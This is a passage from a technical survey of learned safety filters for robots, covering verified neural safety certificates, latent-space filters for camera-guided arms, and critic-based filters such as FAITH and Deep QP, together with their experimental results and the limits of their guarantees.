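All of these proofs require the equations of motion. Li and colleagues call their filter model-free because it evaluates only the critic at run time, but the solver uses $f$ to check the second condition, so the proof holds only for the modelled robot. The proofs by Li and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues also assume no disturbance, whereas the theory by Solanki and colleagues includes one.

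The mixed-integer method also requires $f$ to be piecewise linear. Yang and colleagues replace nonlinear dynamics with a network fitted to simulated data, so their proof applies to the network rather than the original dynamics. They accept this mismatch and leave exact verification for later work.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) tested such a proof on a one-tenth-scale race car. Its theorem uses the same induction as before and assumes that the fitted model is exact throughout the safe set. The fallback steers the car towards the middle of the free corridor. In five runs with randomly placed obstacles, in a realistic simulator with a steering delay and disturbed sensor readings, the task policy collided in all five, the fallback alone in four, and the filter in none.

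A fallback that met the theorem's assumptions and started in the safe set would never collide. So either some runs started outside that set or the simulated car behaved differently from the model, in which steering takes effect instantly and the corridor has a constant width. The filter also brakes whenever the predicted state lies outside the safe set. The theorem does not cover this rule, which may have prevented some collisions. Five runs with no collision are encouraging, but the proof alone cannot explain them.

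Network size also limits verification. Wang and colleagues caution in their tutorial that a function called a certificate may not be possible to verify efficiently. In the worst case, the solver's work doubles with every hidden unit. Yang and colleagues report that even a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours to verify, so they train their networks to have fewer linear pieces. With this and other improvements, they completed proofs for nine problems with two to six state variables, and the final check took between half a second and about five minutes.

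The proved safe sets contained between 40% and 96% of the states from which the policy stayed safe in simulation. One of the nine was a model of a robot dog that has to avoid an obstacle. An earlier, unproved value network rated one starting state as safe, but the robot hit the obstacle after starting there. The proved network rated that whole path as unsafe.

Clement and colleagues searched for whole regions of violations instead of single points. On the hardest of these problems, a six-variable robot arm, this raised the proved share of the safe states from 49% to 70% and cut the average time from more than two hours to 29 minutes. On the race car's four-variable model, the older search had not finished after two and a half hours, but theirs proved 62%. On the cart-pole problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, their safe set was no larger than before, because the violations there have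 curved boundaries that box-shaped regions fit badly.

With at most six state variables, all of these problems are also within reach of a grid, although six is at its limit.

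## Camera-guided arms and high-dimensional robots: filters that rely on the critic alone

A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but it sees the bag only through cameras. Nobody has good equations for how a soft bag folds, and no formula gives the distance to a spill. The proofs for small problems need equations of motion, and a filter that simulates its fallback before each action needs a simulator that its designer trusts. For such tasks, designers train every part of the filter on recordings, and at run time the filter uses only the critic's value to determine whether the fallback takes over.

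### A critic and a fallback trained in a learned simulator

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter, which they call a latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They first train a world model, a pair of networks that together act as a simulator. One compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and the other predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

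A classifier $\ell(z)$ replaces the safety margin. It learns from images that people labelled as safe or failed, and outputs a negative value for failures. The critic and the fallback train with the discounted safety equation on trajectories that the world model predicts, so training them requires no further spills. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state after the proposed action and passes the action if the critic's value there exceeds a threshold.

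One test measured how much accuracy the method loses by working from images. It used a car with three state variables, a problem simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The car drives at 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle. One filter learned from the car's true position and heading, and the other learned from images and the heading.

| | Learned from the true state | Learned from images |
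|---|---|---|
| Judged safe but unsafe, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Judged unsafe but safe, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score (combines both errors; 1 is perfect) | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Safe starts from which the fallback avoids the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The first three rows describe the critic and the last row describes the fallback. The image-based critic looks excellent, but its fallback crashes from 4% of the starts that a perfect controller would survive. If the 250 starts represent the whole safe set, the fallback crashes needlessly from about 3.1% of all states. The critic wrongly rejects only 2.1% of all states, so it must approve at least 1% from which the fallback crashes needlessly. It also approves another 0.3% that no controller could save, which brings the total to at least 1.3%, about four times the critic's own false-safe rate. This estimate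 is rough because it is based on only ten crashes.

The car was also an easy test for the fallback because it could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The program compared three critic outputs and took the highest. The arm has continuous actions, so it needs an actor, and nobody can check that actor against an exact solution.

### Lifting the bag

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories for the real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling the sweets, and in 150 a person spilled them. Labelling the failures took about two and a half hours.

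They then deliberately trained a bad task policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A good task policy lost a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the critic or the fallback caused the remaining spills.

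One later test comes closer to showing this. Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only on a bag of Skittles, then tested it on stiffer bags of M&M's. With one of these, the filter intervened before any sweets fell out, but the fallback could not prevent the spill. Either the critic triggered the intervention too late or the fallback hadn't learned to handle a stiff bag.

*When World Models Lie* describes a safety filter that reacted too late. A simulated arm had to carry a globe past a vase, and the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The critic had learned from the world model's predictions and inherited their errors. The proposed fix compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. It then uses the lowest critic value within a certain distance of the prediction, and this distance grows when recent predictions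 have been poor.

The researchers tested this method on a real arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had ended in failure. When the camera images arrived late, the method rescued twice as many of these movements as the best alternative. It lowers the critic's value but does not retrain the fallback, so handing over to the fallback earlier was enough for many rescues.

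The accompanying theorem is weak. With the settings from the tomato test, it guarantees with 75% probability that the prediction error stays within the assumed distance in at least 55% of time steps, minus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. It does not bound how often the arm fails.

### When the latent state leaves out the obstacle

A better critic cannot help if the latent state lacks the information it needs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. Somewhere in the maze was a block that was visible only in the camera images. The fallback was to brake. They labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed, so the filter learned what its own fallback could achieve.

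The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter based on an ordinary world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair because the model's latent state omitted the block. When the world model was also trained on the safety labels, the filter got 10% of the pairs right. A separate image network trained only on those labels raised this to 86%.

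Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration on 598 recorded hazards to set each filter's threshold, so that the filter would accept a new hazard with a probability of at most 2%. All three filters came close to that rate overall. But the filter that had no information about the block accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate network. It also rejected 30% of the safe actions instead of 16%, and the ball reached 39% of its goals instead of 72%.

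The 2% applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner may propose different ones. The labels also require running the fallback after thousands of actions, which is easy in a simulated maze but would be tedious with a real bag of sweets.

### A critic that has seen only the fallback's actions

A filter that switches to the fallback can prevent a spill but leave the arm holding the bag on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, therefore correct the proposed action gradually, using the same rule that Oh and colleagues used on the Go2. The filter evaluates 7,600 candidate actions at once. Among those that keep at least a set fraction of the current safety value, it applies the one closest to the proposed action. If none qualify, the fallback takes over.

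The critic now has to give accurate values for many actions similar to the task policy's. But its training data come from the fallback's trajectories inside the world model, and a fallback that never grasps the bag provides no examples of lifting or dragging it. The critic therefore learns to evaluate the fallback well but not the actions it has to screen. In the braking car, a critic trained only on braking would have no data for estimating the value of accelerating.

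This is the reverse of the problem with the perfect critic and the weak brakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still work in this case because it uses the critic only to train a good actor.

The remedy is to let the task policy produce half of the training trajectories. In one test, the arm replayed an unsafe diagonal lift from the bag's closed end, which always caused a spill without a filter. With a filter trained without this mixture, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. With a filter trained on the mixture, it spilled less often and slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it.

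A second change produced the best-known result of the paper. A classifier's output jumps from safe to failed, so the critic's value stays high until shortly before a spill and barely distinguishes between actions. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on steep slopes to the classifier's training. They then ran a task policy that sometimes grasped the bag badly, 60 times with each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
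|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction, steep classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The rise from 38% to 80% therefore measures the combined effect of the smoother classifier and gradual correction. The replayed lift is the only evidence for the effect of the mixed training data. No filter spilled anything in its 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

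The mixture also changes what the critic estimates. Nakamura and colleagues take the next action in each stored transition from the same policy as the first action. On task trajectories, the critic therefore estimates what happens if the task policy continues, but the filter needs an estimate of what happens if the fallback takes over. A reckless task policy would make the critic too cautious, while a skilled one could make it rate states as safe that the task policy can handle but the fallback cannot.

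More data may not be enough to teach a critic to choose between actions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) studied filters for a model that turns images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The critics' training data included few situations with both safe and unsafe options, all from one policy. Training on four times as many of these situations improved the critics' rankings slightly but had no detectable effect on how often they picked a safe action.

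### FAITH: one actor trains the critic and another network acts

Sampling thousands of actions becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. For a humanoid with 29 joints, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with a filter network. It takes the state and the task policy's proposal and outputs a corrected action $u$. Its training minimises

$$\|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ \delta - Q(x,u)\},$$

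where $\delta$ is a small margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety. An action with a value of at least $\delta$ costs only its distance from the proposal.

If the critic rates every action below $\delta$, the penalty applies everywhere, and the network has to balance staying close to the proposal against raising the value. With a large $\lambda$ it should choose nearly the safest action. The proof is short. Let $u^*$ be the action with the highest value and $u_\lambda$ the action with the lowest loss. The loss of $u_\lambda$ cannot exceed that of $u^*$, and rearranging gives

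$$Q(x,u^*) - Q(x,u_\lambda) \ \le\ \frac{\|u^* - u_{\text{task}}\|^2}{\lambda}.$$

No separate fallback takes over, so the filter network is the fallback, and the backup actor only supplies the next action in the critic's target. FAITH's claims therefore concern different networks:

| Claim | What it concerns | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The critic gives the best achievable safety value | Critic and backup actor | The backup actor is optimal, with no discount or network error |
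| Training through the filter costs no achievable reward | An ideal filter | The filter blocks exactly the unsafe actions |
| If no action is safe, the filter picks nearly the safest | The exact minimiser of the loss | $\lambda$ is large and the critic is accurate |
| The humanoid stayed safe in 99.95% of walking runs | The trained task policy and filter network | Simulation only |

The second claim applies a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover their trained filter.

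The mismatch in the braking-car example can therefore occur here too. If the backup actor brakes at 5 m/s² but the filter network has learned to output only 4 m/s², the car crashes as it did with the weak fallback.

On a simulated car that drives in circles, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, keeping the critic and the task policy. The share of safe runs fell from 100% to 97%, and the filter became 18 times slower. The network therefore did better than a coarse search, though this doesn't show that it finds the best action.

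Their training data had the opposite gap from the latent barrier function's. The trajectories came from the filtered task policy, so they contained little data on what the backup actor would do. Having the backup actor control the system on some trajectories filled the gap. Without those trajectories, the share of safe runs on the double integrator fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs.

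In the humanoid tests, a run failed if any part of the robot entered a region reserved for people, but falls did not count as failures. Each figure comes from 4,096 simulated runs. The comparison filter is a hand-made barrier function for a simplified model of the robot, used at its most cautious setting.

| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | After a push: safe runs | After a push: reward |
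|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Hand-made barrier function | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

While walking, FAITH was as safe as the cautious hand-made filter and kept more of the reward. A looser setting of the hand-made filter matched FAITH's reward with 99.7% safe runs. After a push, the difference in safety between the two filters could be due to chance. FAITH's reward was lower there because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region, which was sensible. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 15% of failures were avoidable.

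Zhang and colleagues list the discount, learning errors and the finite $\lambda$ as reasons why the trained controller has no formal guarantee. They report no failure statistics for their demonstrations on a real humanoid.

### Deep QP Safety Filter: no actor at all

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, avoid training an actor by learning how each motor affects the safety value. They assume that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do. The value's rate of change is then linear in the action too. One network learns the value $\hat V(x)$, and a second learns its rate of change in the form

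$$\hat r(x,u) = k(x)\cdot u - \max_{u'} k(x)\cdot u' + m(x).$$

The vector $k(x)$ gives the effect of each motor, and $m(x)$ is the rate under the best action. Because the expression is linear in $u$, a simple program finds the maximum exactly. At run time, the filter solves a quadratic program (the "QP" in the name) to find, among the actions that meet the barrier condition $\hat r(x,u) \ge -\alpha \hat V(x)$, the one closest to the proposal. A larger $\alpha$ lets the value fall faster. Both networks learn from recorded transitions, without a model of the robot.

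This removes the error of a badly trained actor, but the controller now depends on the learned derivatives. In the braking car, $V^*$ changes at the rate $v(b/5 - 1)$ when the car brakes at rate $b$, so $k = v/5$ and $m = 0$. The filter requires

$$b \ \ge\ 5 - \frac{\alpha V^*}{k}.$$

If the network learns a $k$ half as large as it should be, the effect is the same as doubling $\alpha$, so the car brakes later but still brakes fully when $V^*$ reaches zero. If $k$ has the wrong sign, the filter accelerates the car towards the wall.

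With several motors, errors in estimating their relative effects also matter, because the filter may rely on a motor that barely helps. The fallback shortfall therefore remains, but it now comes from errors in the derivative. The policy that DeepReach derives from its value network has the same weakness. In Kim and Kim's method, the value and its derivative also come from separate networks, which can contradict each other. They prove that training converges for each network while the other stays fixed, but they don't prove it for both trained together.

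If no action meets the condition, the filter pushes every motor in the direction that $k(x)$ indicates as safest. This never happened on three simulated systems, in a million decisions on each. On a one-legged hopping robot, it happened in 0.23% of decisions. These figures measure how often the networks found no acceptable action, but would not include any cases in which they wrongly accepted one.

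On the double integrator, plots of the learned value and derivatives closely resemble the exact ones. On two harder systems, a task policy trained with the filter failed much less often during training than policies trained with other safety methods. A version that used the same kind of critic but switched abruptly to the safest action did worse, which suggests that gradual correction accounts for part of the improvement.

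### The case for relying on a critic

These filters work on problems that the stricter methods cannot yet handle. The latent state for the bag contains almost 100,000 numbers, too many for any grid or solver. Simulating more than 50 candidate actions in the arm's world model ran a large graphics processor out of memory, whereas the critic evaluated all 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Describing the failure took an afternoon of labelling images, and no one had to define a spill in terms of positions and forces.

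The filter should also be compared with other options for the same robot. In a simulated test by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Its task policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks but still toppled them in 36% of 50 runs. A critic that estimated the probability of failure reduced this to 28%, or to 22% with a stricter threshold that left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The latent safety filter reduced it to 20%, and the arm finished the task in all the other runs.
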